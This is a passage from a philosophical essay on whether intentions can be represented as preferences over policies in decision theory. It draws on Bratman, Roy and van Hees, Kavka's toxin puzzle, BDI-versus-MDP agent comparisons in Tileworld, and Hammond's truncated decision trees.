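| Paint whatever happens | 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.00 |
| Take the trip whatever happens | 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 11 + 0.05 × 8 = 8.45 |

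Her intention matches "paint unless there is a leak", which is worth 0.15 less than the best policy. If reconsidering on a fine morning lowered her utility by more than 1, her ordinary utilities would explain why she paints anyway. This example assumes that reconsidering doesn't lower her utility at all, so the representation has to account for the difference.

### Ranking the policies

The simplest ranking puts policies under which she paints on Saturday above all others. Only "paint whatever happens" has her paint on every morning, so she would paint even a soaked wall. The ranking therefore has to include the circumstances that end the plan. Let a policy count as carrying out the plan if she paints whenever the wall is dry. Of the two policies that do so, her ordinary utilities favour "paint unless there is a leak", which gives the right act on all three mornings.

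We can express this ranking in numbers by adding a bonus to both policies that carry out the plan. On Monday, any bonus above 0.15 is enough. With a bonus of 0.5, "paint unless there is a leak" is worth 10.4, compared with 10.05 for painting only on an ordinary morning. But if Saturday is fine and she compares the policies again, continuing with her plan is worth 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 and taking the trip is worth 11, because the trip's advantage counted for only 0.15 × 1 on Monday and now counts in full. She will take the trip unless the bonus is greater than 1 or she continues to act on Monday's ranking. McClennen's resolute chooser does continue to act on the earlier ranking, but the ranking itself does not explain why she should.

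This representation also doesn't specify what she would do if the neighbour calls, because none of the eight policies covers that case. We could add the call to the tree, but it was not part of her plan on Monday. She can intend to paint without having listed everything that would make her stop.

### Giving value to keeping the plan

We can instead redescribe the outcomes, so that "painted, as planned" is worth more than "painted". Suppose keeping the plan adds 2 whenever she paints. On a fine morning, painting is worth 12 and the trip 11, so she paints. If the wall is soaked, painting is worth −8 and the trip 8, so she goes. If the neighbour calls, helping is worth 100 and painting 12, so she helps. We don't need a separate list of circumstances that end the plan, because any important enough consideration outweighs the added 2.

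This works well on Saturday but badly on Monday. With the bonus, adopting the plan has an expected utility of 0.80 × 12 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 8 = 11.8, compared with 10.05 without a plan. She would therefore have a reason to make plans just to collect bonuses. For example, she would gain another 2 by also planning to drink a glass of water at nine o'clock and then drinking it.

A penalty for dropping the plan avoids this. If she loses 2 by taking the trip after deciding to paint, she acts the same on Saturday as before. But adopting the plan is now worth 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × (8 − 2) = 9.8, so she would do better not to plan. Planning might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting the paint cheaply by ordering early. We cannot tell from her behaviour on Saturday whether she has a bonus or a penalty, although they have opposite effects on whether she should make plans.

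Van Hees and Roy (2007) formalize this idea in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* by letting a payoff depend on both the path an agent takes through the tree and the plan with which she takes it. In their main example, Bratman's two pilots both drop their bombs, but Terror Bomber is more likely to be prosecuted for war crimes because he intended to kill the children. The pilots' payoffs therefore differ even though they have done the same thing.

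The pilots' payoffs differ because the intention has a consequence of its own. But nothing happens to the painter on Saturday as a result of having planned, and we added her bonus only to make the utilities match her acts. Also, in 2008 Roy knew of no theorem about when an agent's choices can be represented by payoffs that depend on plans, although such theorems exist for ordinary utilities.

### Removing options first

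A filter is closer to how Bratman describes intentions. On Saturday the painter doesn't consider the trip and compares only ways of painting, such as starting with the ceiling or with the walls. Gauthier also gives commitments this role, in a passage quoted in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022). He holds that it can be rational to restrict one's later deliberation to actions "intentionally compatible" with a commitment, provided one expects to do better than if one had never made it. On a fine Saturday the painter would fail this condition, because without the plan she would have taken the trip and got 11. Gauthier's filter would therefore release her when Bratman's would not.

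In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy defines filtering precisely. The agent intends to get an outcome in a certain set, and she discards every option that gives her a probability below *p* of doing so. She keeps only options that guarantee an intended outcome if *p* is 1, and discards nothing and maximises utility as usual if *p* is 0.

Suppose the painter intends to have a properly painted room and sets *p* at 0.5. If the wall is dry, painting has a 95% chance of success and passes, while the trip has no chance and is discarded. If the wall is soaked, painting has a 10% chance, so neither option passes. (In Roy's model some option always passes, because his agent can choose any gamble over the outcomes.) If no option passes, that is at least a sign that the plan needs rethinking. But the filter fails when the neighbour calls. Painting still has a 95% chance of success,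 so she discards the option of helping before considering how much better it is. To avoid this, she needs a separate rule for lifting the filter.

| Morning | What she should do | Ranking of policies | Value on keeping the plan | Filter with no rule for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Paint | Paint | Paint | Paint |
| Fine | Paint | Paint, if she keeps Monday's ranking | Paint | Paint |
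| Leak | Take the trip | Take the trip | Take the trip | No option passes |
| Neighbour calls | Help | No instruction | Help | Paint |

All three representations pass the expected-course test, because the painter paints on an ordinary morning. Valuing the plan does best on the change test, but it fails the deliberation test because she has to weigh the trip against painting every time. The filter comes closest to passing that test, because she never weighs the trip.

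One can turn the filter back into a ranking by placing all the discarded options together at the bottom, and the agent would then choose the same option. Roy rejects this because filtering was meant to reduce the number of options, and an agent with the new ranking still has all of them as options. Two people could therefore choose alike in every case the filter covers, even though only one of them compares the trip with painting. Limited agents filter partly to save effort, but this difference would remain even if comparing options took no effort.

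The new ranking expresses the filter as a preference over options, but it may not fit expected utility either. If *p* is 0.5, an option with a 50% chance of success keeps its place, while an almost identical option with a 49% chance falls to the bottom. Expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities, so no assignment of utilities to the outcomes produces this jump.

### A utility function for almost anything

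If a preference over policies fits what a person does, that is only weak evidence that her intention is that preference, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to the policy she follows and 0 to every other policy, she maximises utility whether she is carrying out a plan, acting from habit or wandering about. We can do the same for the man who took the drug and burned his manuscripts, although he was not carrying out a plan to burn them.

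Roy proves a related result for an agent who intends to get one of a set of outcomes. He assigns a utility of 1 to each outcome in the set and 0 to all others, so an option's expected utility is the probability that it fulfils her intention. He shows that this expected utility function represents a ranking of options by how well they serve the intention, provided that her plans for different events fit together in certain ways. One of these conditions is so strong that he doubts whether all agents meet it.

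For the painter, this function gives 0.95 to painting a dry wall and 0 to the trip, so she paints on ordinary and fine mornings. She also paints when the wall is soaked, because painting still gets 0.10 and the trip 0, and when the neighbour needs a lift. We can write her intention as a utility function, but the function leaves out why she wanted to paint the room, and therefore when she should give up the intention.

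The claim that intentions are preferences has more content if we restrict the utilities in advance. Suppose we require that keeping a plan always adds the same amount of utility. When she paints on a fine morning, we learn that this amount is more than 1. The next week she plans a swim worth 10 to her, and drops it for a film worth 10.5. The amount would have to be less than 0.5, so no single amount fits both choices, which is evidence against the proposal. If we allow a different amount for each plan, we can fit both choices, but we could have fitted any others as well.

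Decision theorists face the same problem when they redescribe outcomes to defend expected utility. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines this defence in several cases, including the Allais gambles. Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli consider this "utterly unpractical" for modelling regret, and accepts that for some purposes it may be easier to define utility only over material goods and change the rule. For the painter, changing the rule would mean leaving her utilities for painting and the trip as they are and adding a rule about plans.

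### Preferring something because one intends it

Suppose that on Monday the painter thought Saturday and Sunday equally good for painting, and picked Saturday. On Wednesday a friend offers her a ticket to a weekend festival, valid for either day, and she chooses Sunday. If he asks why, she will say she is painting on Saturday. She prefers policies that leave Saturday free because she intends to paint then. If her intention were nothing more than this preference, her answer would be using the preference to explain itself.

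Someone who identifies intentions with preferences can avoid the circularity. A general preference for painting on Saturday can explain a narrower preference for the Sunday ticket, just as a general intention can explain a narrower one. But the agent had no such general preference before she picked Saturday, so the defender must say that picking Saturday consisted in coming to prefer it.

However, people can come to prefer something without deciding on it. Suppose that instead of picking a day, she hears that Saturday will be cooler and that paint dries better in cool weather. She now ranks Saturday first, but she hasn't made up her mind and may wait for Friday's forecast. Her ranking of the policies could be the same in both stories, but she would tell her friend that she can't come on Saturday only in the one where she has picked the day.

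How serious this is depends on what we take utilities to be. On the standard approach, utilities only summarise preferences, so a utility function over policies can describe the painter's preferences after she has decided but cannot explain them. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* contrasts this with a proposal by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which derives an agent's preferences over acts from her own probabilities and utilities. Utilities could then explain preferences, but we would still need to know why deciding on Saturday changed them.

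Some preferences similarly depend on longer-lasting commitments. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes Joe, who can afford either cake or fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health and plans to eat well, though he knows he will feel tempted. If he is sophisticated, he reduces the craving beforehand by drinking a litre of water, which makes him uncomfortable. If he is resolute, he simply takes the fruit. DesRoches argues that when Joe acts on his plan, he expresses a preference that we cannot fully understand in terms of preferences alone, because it rests on a commitment that gives him reasons.

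This supports the general point that something else may be needed to explain a preference. It gives weaker support for treating *intentions* as separate, because Joe values his health, and so has the same reason to choose the fruit, whether or not he has made a plan. The painter's case isolates the intention better, because she had no reason to favour Saturday until she picked it.

### Intentions as sets of outcomes

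The most developed attempt to add intentions to decision theory, van Hees and Roy's *Intentions and Plans in Decision and Game Theory* (2006), leaves open whether intentions can be defined in terms of preferences, beliefs or strategies. It introduces intentions as an extra element of the model and examines what conditions one might impose on them.

In this model, an intention is a set of outcomes, and having the intention means aiming to get one of them. An intention to holiday in Holland, for example, is the set of all outcomes in which the agent holidays there. In the version in Roy's dissertation, the agent's intentions satisfy four conditions:

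- **Feasibility.** The agent intends something, and does not intend the impossible. Formally, she has at least one intention, and the empty set is not one of them.
- **Agglomeration.** If she intends *A* and intends *B*, then she intends to achieve both together, which is the set of outcomes that *A* and *B* share.
- **Closure.** If she intends *A*, she also intends anything that *A* implies. Someone who intends to holiday in Leiden also intends to holiday in Holland.
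- **Link to preference.** Suppose she intends "*A* or *B*", and prefers every outcome in *A* to every outcome in *B*. Then she intends *A*.

Roy illustrates the link with a person who prefers Holland to France for a holiday. If he doesn't intend to go to Holland, he doesn't intend to go to "Holland or France" either. The condition seems modest, since it only stops him from leaving open an option he thinks is worse.

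Together, though, the conditions are very restrictive. Suppose he can go to Amsterdam (worth 10 to him), Leiden (10), Paris (6) or Lyon (4). Feasibility requires him to intend something, and whatever he intends implies that he goes to one of the four cities, so closure requires him to intend to go to one of the four. He prefers both Dutch cities to both French ones, so the link requires him to intend to go to Amsterdam or Leiden. If he also intended to go to Paris, agglomeration would require him to intend a holiday in both Paris and a Dutch city. No outcome fits that intention, so feasibility rules it out.

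The same argument works for any finite set of outcomes, divided into the best ones and the rest. By closure, the agent intends the whole set, so by the link she intends the set of best outcomes. Each of her other intentions must then overlap with that set. Because there are finitely many outcomes, all her intentions combine into a most precise one, which can contain only best outcomes. Roy proves that, given the other three conditions, the link to preference holds exactly when her most precise intention contains only best outcomes.

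The traveller may still intend to go to Amsterdam, although he likes Leiden equally well. His intention then determines which city he will go to, since his utilities do not. In this model, breaking such ties is all an intention adds when someone chooses alone. This can be useful, because he can book a hotel in only one city, but it never leads him to an outcome he likes less.

This result follows from the assumed condition linking intention to preference. On a fine Saturday the painter prefers the trip, so under this condition she could not intend to paint. Nor could she intend on Monday to "paint unless there is a leak", since that policy is worth 9.9 and another is worth 10.05. If we drop the condition, the model can describe her again, but an intention may then lead her to an act with lower expected utility. The theorem therefore shows that intentions are only tie-breakers for anyone who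 never intends an outcome she thinks is worse than another she could have, not for agents in general.

In the 2007 paper, van Hees and Roy add intentions to act, which they represent as full or partial plans of action. They argue that an ideal agent's intentions are then complete plans, as long as the intentions have no consequences of their own. This reduces intentions to plans, not to preferences. If two plans are equally good, the agent's preferences are the same whichever she adopts, so the model still has to record which plan she adopted.

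They also require that some plan the agent intends to carry out *guarantees* an intended outcome, so a person can intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery. This requirement is hard to accept in everyday cases. The painter has only a 95% chance of success, yet she would normally say she intends to have a painted room. Sinhababu rejects any such requirement. He describes a basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line just before time runs out. The player knows such shots rarely go in, but his teammates would be upset if he said afterwards that he had not intended to score.

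### Policies one can prefer but not intend

Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder case for the proposal. In it, a billionaire pays a person for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not she later drinks it. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her and the day of illness that the toxin causes is worth −1. Van Hees and Roy model forming the intention as a move in the tree.

| Policy | Utility |
|---|---|
| Form the intention, then don't drink | 100 |
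| Form the intention, then drink | 99 |
| Don't form the intention | 0 |

She prefers the policy in the top row but cannot coherently plan to follow it. If she plans to form the intention to drink and also plans not to drink, she is planning to have an intention that she already means to abandon. Van Hees and Roy therefore require that if her plan includes forming an intention to do something, it also includes doing it when the time comes. Only the two lower rows meet this condition, but maximising utility requires the top one.

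Van Hees and Roy generalise the conflict in Kavka's story. They prove that for any tree in which the agent can form an intention to do something and later do something else instead, there are payoffs under which she cannot both maximise her expected payoff and keep her intentions consistent with each other.

Someone who wants to write intentions as preferences could restrict the ranking to policies that a person can consistently intend. The policy in the top row would then drop out, and "form the intention, then drink" would come first. But we need to know what forming an intention commits a person to before we can decide which policies to rank, so the ranking would give the right answer only because we had used facts about intentions to construct it.

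### The best case on each side

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman names Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland as philosophers who explicitly reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. Sinhababu's later reduction uses more than a ranking of policies. On his account, a person intends something if three things are true of her. She desires it. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that acting in a certain way then would make the thing more likely. And if she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start acting, without further reasoning.

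The painter wants a freshly painted room. She believes that Saturday will come and that getting out the roller then would help. When she sees that it is Saturday, she will start. Sinhababu argues that her desire and beliefs also explain the functions that Bratman assigns to intentions. She looks for means, such as a shop that sells paint, because desire directs attention to whatever would help satisfy it. She does not consider a Saturday trip because she believes that she will be painting, just as someone who believes that he won't be Pope at noon does not consider issuing a papal bull then. That she does not keep reconsidering needs no special explanation, since people don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either.

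Sinhababu also claims to explain why some intentions last longer than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after the first because his hunger has faded, even though he has learned nothing new. An intention based on a more stable desire lasts longer. Sinhababu doubts that Bratman's account can explain this difference. Anyone who finds these explanations convincing has a good reason not to add intentions as a separate kind of mental state, because desires and beliefs are needed in any case.

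But even if Sinhababu is right, an intention is more than a preference over policies. His account also includes a belief about what acting would help to bring about, and it requires that the desire and this belief would move the agent to act without further reasoning. A ranking of policies has nothing corresponding to that requirement, which distinguishes the painter who has chosen Saturday from the one who thinks Saturday is best but is waiting for the forecast.

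The strongest case against the reduction comes from ties like that of Buridan's ass, because a person can go from undecided to decided without changing her evaluation of the options. The painter's choice of Saturday would be the only evidence that she slightly preferred it.

Sinhababu's and Bratman's accounts predict different behavior from the painter. Sinhababu discusses a woman on her way to a bar who wants vodka and tequila about equally, and whose intention may change several times on the way as her desires fluctuate. If the painter's intention depended in the same way on the strength of her desires, she should switch to Sunday as soon as it seems slightly more appealing. On Bratman's account, she should normally stay with Saturday. If she has already bought a festival ticket for Sunday, both accounts predict that she will keep to Saturday, so distinguishing them requires a case in which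 she has picked a day but not yet arranged anything around it.

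## What do plans do for agents that cannot work everything out in advance?

The painter had only eight policies for her Saturday, so we could compare them by hand. Larger problems soon have more policies than any person or computer could examine. People cope by making partial plans and filling them in later, and since the 1980s computer scientists have built artificial agents that do something similar. If plans matter only because they save effort, expected-utility theory might explain intentions after all, as tools that let a limited agent do almost as well as an unlimited one.

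### Counting policies

Tileworld is a simple test environment for artificial agents. In the simplified version, an agent moves around a square grid, one square at a time in any of eight directions, and scores by reaching holes that appear and disappear at random. A state of this world consists of the agent's position and which squares contain holes. A 3 × 3 grid has 9 positions and 2⁹ = 512 arrangements of holes, so it has 9 × 512 = 4,608 states.

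If all eight moves are available in every state, there are 8⁴⁶⁰⁸ policies, a number with more than 4,000 digits.

Nobody has to list them all, because the effort of backward induction and related methods depends on the number of states. But that number also grows quickly. Simari and Parsons calculated it for grids of up to 10 × 10 in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, and the same formula gives the last row here.

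| Grid | Positions × arrangements of holes | States |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 × 2⁹ | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 × 2¹⁶ | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 × 2²⁵ | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 × 2⁴⁹ | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 × 20 | 400 × 2⁴⁰⁰ | about 10¹²³ |

In 2004 they put the limit for an exact solution at a 4 × 4 grid, or perhaps 5 × 5. Faster computers raise this limit only slightly, because going from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 multiplies the number of states by almost 3,000.

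### Ruling out options and grouping the rest

In his example of a couple who go to a football match or a concert, Roy asks how the woman's problem came to have only two options, since she could also have stayed at home, visited her mother or gone shopping. Suppose she could do six things that evening, travel in four ways and wear five outfits, which gives 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations. If she already intends to go to either the match or the concert, she can drop the other four activities, leaving 40 combinations. She can group these into two options, the match and the concert, because her plan does not yet require her to decide how to travel or what to wear.

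Roy uses "deliberative strategy" for any process that turns one set of options into another. Such a strategy complies with a plan if it removes the options that conflict with the plan and groups together those that differ only in details the plan does not yet specify. He conjectures that a vague plan simplifies a problem mostly by grouping options, and a detailed plan mostly by removing them. A short list of options also helps someone who cannot rank every pair, since she is more likely to be able to rank two options than 120.

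The plan also determines what she should think about next. Once she has chosen the concert, she can decide how to get there, and then what to wear. She considers 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 options in turn, instead of 40 combinations. This works well if the choices have little effect on one another. But if she could cycle to the match and would need an expensive taxi to reach the concert, she may choose the concert and discover too late that the match would have been better.

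People also simplify their problems by ignoring some possibilities. Roy borrows an example from Bratman, in which a man deciding whether to cycle to a bookshop takes it for granted that it won't rain, although he would not bet everything he owns on it. Under expected-utility theory, he would include a rainy branch with a small probability. If ten such matters could each go either way, he would have to consider 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Taking eight of them for granted leaves four cases.

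In a footnote, Roy raises a serious objection to his own account. To remove 80 of the 120 combinations, the woman would apparently need to have all 120 in mind, which she was supposed to be unable to do. He suggests that people may remove options unconsciously, or that some people start with very few options and add to them. The second suggestion is more promising, because someone who intends to go to a concert can begin by asking which trams stop near the hall and never need a list that includes her mother's house.

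### When two people's intentions clash

Removing options is riskier when other people do it too. Roy (2009), in *A dynamic-epistemic hybrid logic for intentions and information changes in strategic games*, studies a procedure that he and van Hees call "cleaning". Each player removes every action that would make his or her intentions impossible to achieve. These removals may make further outcomes impossible, so the players can repeat the procedure with the remaining actions.

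In one of Roy's games, Ann and Bob each choose between Restaurant A and Restaurant B without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The result of cleaning depends on what they intended beforehand.

| Ann intends to meet | Bob intends to meet | Left after one round | Left after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | At A | Both go to A | Both go to A |
| At A | At B | Ann goes to A, Bob goes to B | Nothing |
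| At A or B | At B | Ann goes to A or B, Bob goes to B | Both go to B |
| At A or B | At A or B | Everything | Everything |

If Ann intends to meet at A and Bob intends to meet at B, Ann removes B in the first round and Bob removes A. Ann can now reach only the outcome where she is at A and he is at B. She does not intend that outcome, so she removes A in the second round. Bob removes B for the same reason, which leaves both of them with no options.

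This cannot happen to someone who acts alone and intends an outcome she can reach, because she always keeps the action that leads to it. Ann and Bob each satisfy Bratman's consistency requirement if they consider only their own plans and what is possible in the game. To avoid the clash, each also has to consider the other's intentions when forming their own. If Ann intends only to meet Bob somewhere, his firmer intention settles where they meet. If both are equally flexible, cleaning removes nothing and they still have to guess.

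Ann can carry out the second round only if she knows what Bob intends and that he will act on it. Roy shows that one round of cleaning has the same effect as a public announcement that nobody will choose an action that rules out what they intend, if their intentions are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the intentions, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Without that knowledge, Ann goes to Restaurant A and waits alone. Losing all her options would be better, because she would discover the problem before leaving home.

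### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are computer programs based partly on Bratman's account of planning. Bratman developed the approach with David Israel and Martha Pollack, largely because they thought decision-theoretic calculation was too demanding for an agent with limited resources. A BDI agent keeps a record of its beliefs about the world, the states it could aim for (its desires), and the states it has committed itself to bringing about (its intentions).

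Such an agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, deliberates about which state to aim for, and finds a sequence of actions that should lead there, often by looking in a library of ready-made plans. It then starts to carry out the actions. If something goes wrong, or a better aim becomes available, it may look for a new plan or adopt a new intention.

The usual decision-theoretic alternative is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each action in each state. It usually includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The solution is a policy that maximises the expected total of discounted rewards.

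An MDP agent does all its calculation before it starts and then only has to look up what to do. A BDI agent starts sooner but has to plan as it goes, and may have to stop and plan again when an action fails.

### From a policy to a plan and back

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to translate between the two approaches. To derive a plan from a policy, they follow the policy from the agent's current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, and stop at a state that is better than its neighbours. That state becomes the intention, and the actions that lead to it become the plan. In one example, the agent is in state 18, where the policy prescribes action 3. This should lead to state 23, where the policy prescribes action 2, which should lead to state 28. The agent intends to reach state 28, and its plan is action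 3 followed by action 2.

The plan matches the policy while events go as expected, but may stop matching it when they don't. If action 3 leads to an unexpected state, for example, the policy still prescribes an action but the plan doesn't.

To build a policy from a plan, Simari and Parsons give the states along the plan rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, and all other states 0. An agent that always moves towards higher values then follows the plan. They then apply value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from those of its neighbours, so that the values spread outwards from the path. An agent that strays will then head back to the path. One can stop value iteration early and still have a usable policy, because the states along the plan have rising values from the start.

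Simari and Parsons describe these numbers both as values of states and as rewards, but a robot that adds up rewards may never finish the plan. Suppose it gets 1 for moving from the hall to the stairs, 2 for moving from the stairs to the attic, where its task ends, and nothing for going back. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the robot is on the stairs and goes straight to the attic, it gets 2. If it first returns to the hall and climbs the stairs again, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. Going back is better every time it reaches the stairs, so it never reaches the attic.

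Simari and Parsons also claim that their method yields a policy that conforms to any given set of plans. This fails if two plans require different actions in the same state. Suppose one plan takes the robot from the bedroom through the hall to the kitchen, and another takes it from the bathroom through the hall to the study. A policy gives only one action for the hall. The robot can follow both plans if its state description includes the plan it is currently carrying out, but this adds a record of its intention.

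In the other direction, they argue that a BDI agent's best plan always follows the optimal policy. They state this for worlds where the results of actions are certain, where they are uncertain, and where the agent has only probabilities about which state it is in. In each case the BDI agent must choose both the best intention and the best plan for achieving it. It must also consider equally good states in the same order as the MDP agent, or the two may break ties differently.

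The first requirement is the hard one to meet. In one formula, Simari and Parsons divide each reward by the number of moves the agent takes to reach it. A hole worth 10 that takes five moves to reach scores 10/5 = 2, while a hole worth 6 that takes two moves scores 6/2 = 3. A BDI agent that picks its target before its route may well choose the hole worth 10. To choose correctly, it would have to work out both routes before forming an intention, and then it would no longer save effort by forming the intention first. Simari and Parsons say this is why BDI agents struggle to act optimally.

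They also describe how to turn a BDI agent's behaviour into a single policy, by letting the agent deliberate in every possible state and recording the action it chooses in each. They accept that this takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. So one can write a limited agent's behaviour as a policy, but only by doing the computation that its plans let it avoid.

The resulting policy may also misdescribe an agent that sticks to its intentions. Suppose the robot would choose the kitchen if it deliberated afresh in the hall, so a table of fresh decisions lists the kitchen. If the robot arrives in the hall already intending to go to the study, and does not reconsider, it goes to the study instead.

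### An experiment in Tileworld

In a world small enough to solve exactly, a BDI agent can match the optimal MDP policy but cannot beat it. In larger worlds an MDP agent has to use an approximation, so it was an open question which kind of agent would do better there. Simari and Parsons compared the two on 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 grids, with 20 runs at each of several speeds of change. They scored each agent by the proportion of the holes that appeared that it reached.

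On the smaller grid, the most successful approximation tested tracked only the three nearest holes. This reduces the number of states from about 3 × 10¹⁶ to fewer than a million, but the agent can no longer tell whether a distant hole has others around it. The approximation still scored higher than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan without losing any time.

On the 20 × 20 grid, Simari and Parsons again used an approximation based on three holes, and another that combined four solved 4 × 4 grids into a window around the agent. This window let the agent see only three squares in each direction. The BDI agent could see the whole grid but lost time whenever it planned. It did far better than both approximations when the holes changed slowly, and never did worse. At the highest speeds, all the scores were close because holes often vanished before any agent could reach them. Simari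 and Parsons published the scores as curves, so readers can rank the agents but can't determine the exact margins.

They call the work preliminary and their approximations crude. It is also unclear whether the BDI agent did better on the 20 × 20 grid because it used plans or because it could see distant holes outside the MDP agent's window. To test this, one could give the BDI agent the same narrow view, or give the MDP agent a rough map of the whole grid.

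### When is it worth thinking again?

A BDI agent's success depends largely on how often it reconsiders its plan. In Tileworld research, a "bold" agent finishes its current plan before making another, and a "cautious" one reconsiders after every action. Suppose planning takes as long as two moves. On a ten-move plan, a cautious agent that reconsiders after each of the first nine moves loses the time of 18 moves, which is more than the plan takes. A bold agent loses none, but it may walk all the way to a hole that has disappeared.

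We can treat the choice of whether to reconsider a plan as an ordinary decision. If reconsidering takes two steps, and has probability q of producing a new plan that saves five steps but otherwise confirms the old one, it saves 5q − 2 steps on average. It is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 0.4. Each time the agent reconsiders, it loses 1.5 steps on average in a slow world where q is 0.1, and gains 1 in a fast world where q is 0.6.

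According to Simari and Parsons, Kinny and Georgeff found in experiments that an agent's performance depends on how often it reconsiders, how fast the world changes, how much the agent knows and how reliably its actions succeed. Schut and Wooldridge then compared several methods for deciding when to reconsider. With Parsons, they also used an MDP to make this decision, and the BDI agent that Simari and Parsons tested came from that work. So the agent that won on the large grid drew on decision theory as well as on plans.

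This suggests that expected-utility theory can account for intentions by applying to the agent's rule for reconsidering its plans. The agent keeps to its plan without comparing its options, but it follows the rule for reconsidering that has the highest expected utility. Bratman similarly judges habits of reconsidering by their expected long-run effects. Roy proposes something comparable for deliberative strategies. If two strategies lead to equally complicated problems, but the best decision in one problem is far better than the best decision in the other, the strategy that leads to the better decision is more rational.

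Deciding whether to reconsider a plan takes time too, so an agent could ask whether that decision is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. At some point it has to follow a rule without first calculating whether to. A designer can work out a good rule in advance and build it into the agent, but people have to rely on habits they did not choose by calculation, although they can sometimes improve them.

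Even with a perfect rule, the higher-level theory still includes the intention. A rule such as "reconsider only after a surprise" applies only to an agent that has already settled on something. To write the rule as a policy, we have to include the agent's current intention in the state, as we did for the robot in the hall. We can then use expected utility to determine when the intention is worth keeping. In *GROVE*, Leask similarly combines intentions with expected utility in a model of how BDI agents revise their intentions. BDI agents do this to keep their intentions consistent with their beliefs and with one another, and Leask argues that a rational agent must also consider whether its intentions are still the best ones.

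Saving the effort of reconsidering also justifies sticking to a plan less often than one might expect. The theatre-goer can avoid that effort by not reopening her decision, but this gives the painter no reason to paint on a fine Saturday, because she already knows that the trip would be better. If she ought to paint anyway, it must be for the kind of reason that McClennen defends.

### Decision trees with their ends cut off

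Limited agents can also save effort without forming intentions. Peter Hammond, who earlier defended expected utility for every finite decision tree, considers trees that are too large to analyse in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026). He proposes that the agent cut off the parts it cannot work out and replace each with its own estimate of the expected utility it would have found by analysing that part. The agent then applies backward induction to the remaining tree.

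Suppose a student can take a job worth 5 to her or start a doctorate. She has an even chance of getting the supervisor she wants, but she cannot work out everything that might follow. She estimates the doctorate at 8 with that supervisor and 4 with anyone else, so its expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and she starts it. Once she knows her supervisor, she can forget the branch that did not happen and use the effort she saves to look further ahead on the branch that did. She then uses this more detailed decision tree to make her next decision, and repeats the process for later ones.

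Chess programs rely on estimates of this kind. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program plays out many partly random games from a position and uses the average result as its estimate. Hammond notes that AlphaZero, which combines this search with a neural network, could beat the best human players at Go. Approximations can therefore succeed in problems far too large to solve exactly, so the defeat of two crude approximations in Tileworld does not show that large problems require plans.

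Hammond's agent does not need intentions. It makes each choice using the decision tree it has at that point, and Hammond defines its behaviour there without reference to what it planned before. Its actions cannot conflict with a plan because the theory does not include plans.

Cutting off a tree also differs from making a partial plan. The student's tree is detailed about the near future and has only a number for the distant future. Her intention to get a doctorate may instead fix the distant goal and leave the next steps open. The intention to finish in four years gives her a reason to look for a topic this month, but the estimate of 8, which represents how good the doctorate is likely to be, does not.

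Following a plan can also lead an agent into mistakes that a fresh look should prevent. Hammond's example is a 2006 game between Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, and the program Deep Fritz. On his 34th move, Kramnik moved his queen and overlooked that his opponent could checkmate him at once. He had been planning the move since his 29th. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so fixed on this plan that he did not revise his picture of the game. But Kramnik said afterwards that he had recalculated after every move. If so, a rule about how often to reconsider would not have saved him, because he already reconsidered often enough but kept checking the same line instead of looking for moves that his plan had left out.

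### Would an ideal agent need intentions?

Hammond also considers decision trees that grow in ways nobody could have predicted, which he calls "enlivened". He illustrates this with the story of Ulysses. A naive sailor sees only two routes, a short one past the sirens' island and a longer one around it. The sorceress Circe first warns Ulysses that sailors who hear the song stay and die. Then she tells him he can block the crew's ears with wax, and finally that the crew can tie him to the mast so that he can listen. At each stage, Ulysses gets a new tree with possibilities the old one lacked, rather than just learning which branch of the old tree he is on.

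Roy's claim that an ideal agent's plans are simply policies depends on the agent having unlimited powers of calculation and a decision tree that already includes everything it might learn. An agent that calculated perfectly but had never heard of the wax could not have a policy for using it. At most, it could adjust its estimate for the whole voyage to allow for surprises, and make a new policy when a surprise came.

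Such an agent would have to revise its policies, but it could do so without effort, so the need for revision does not show that it would need intentions. Any reason it has to settle matters in advance must come from elsewhere. For example, it may have to choose between two equally good days, foresee that its tastes will change, or want help from a neighbour who needs to trust it.

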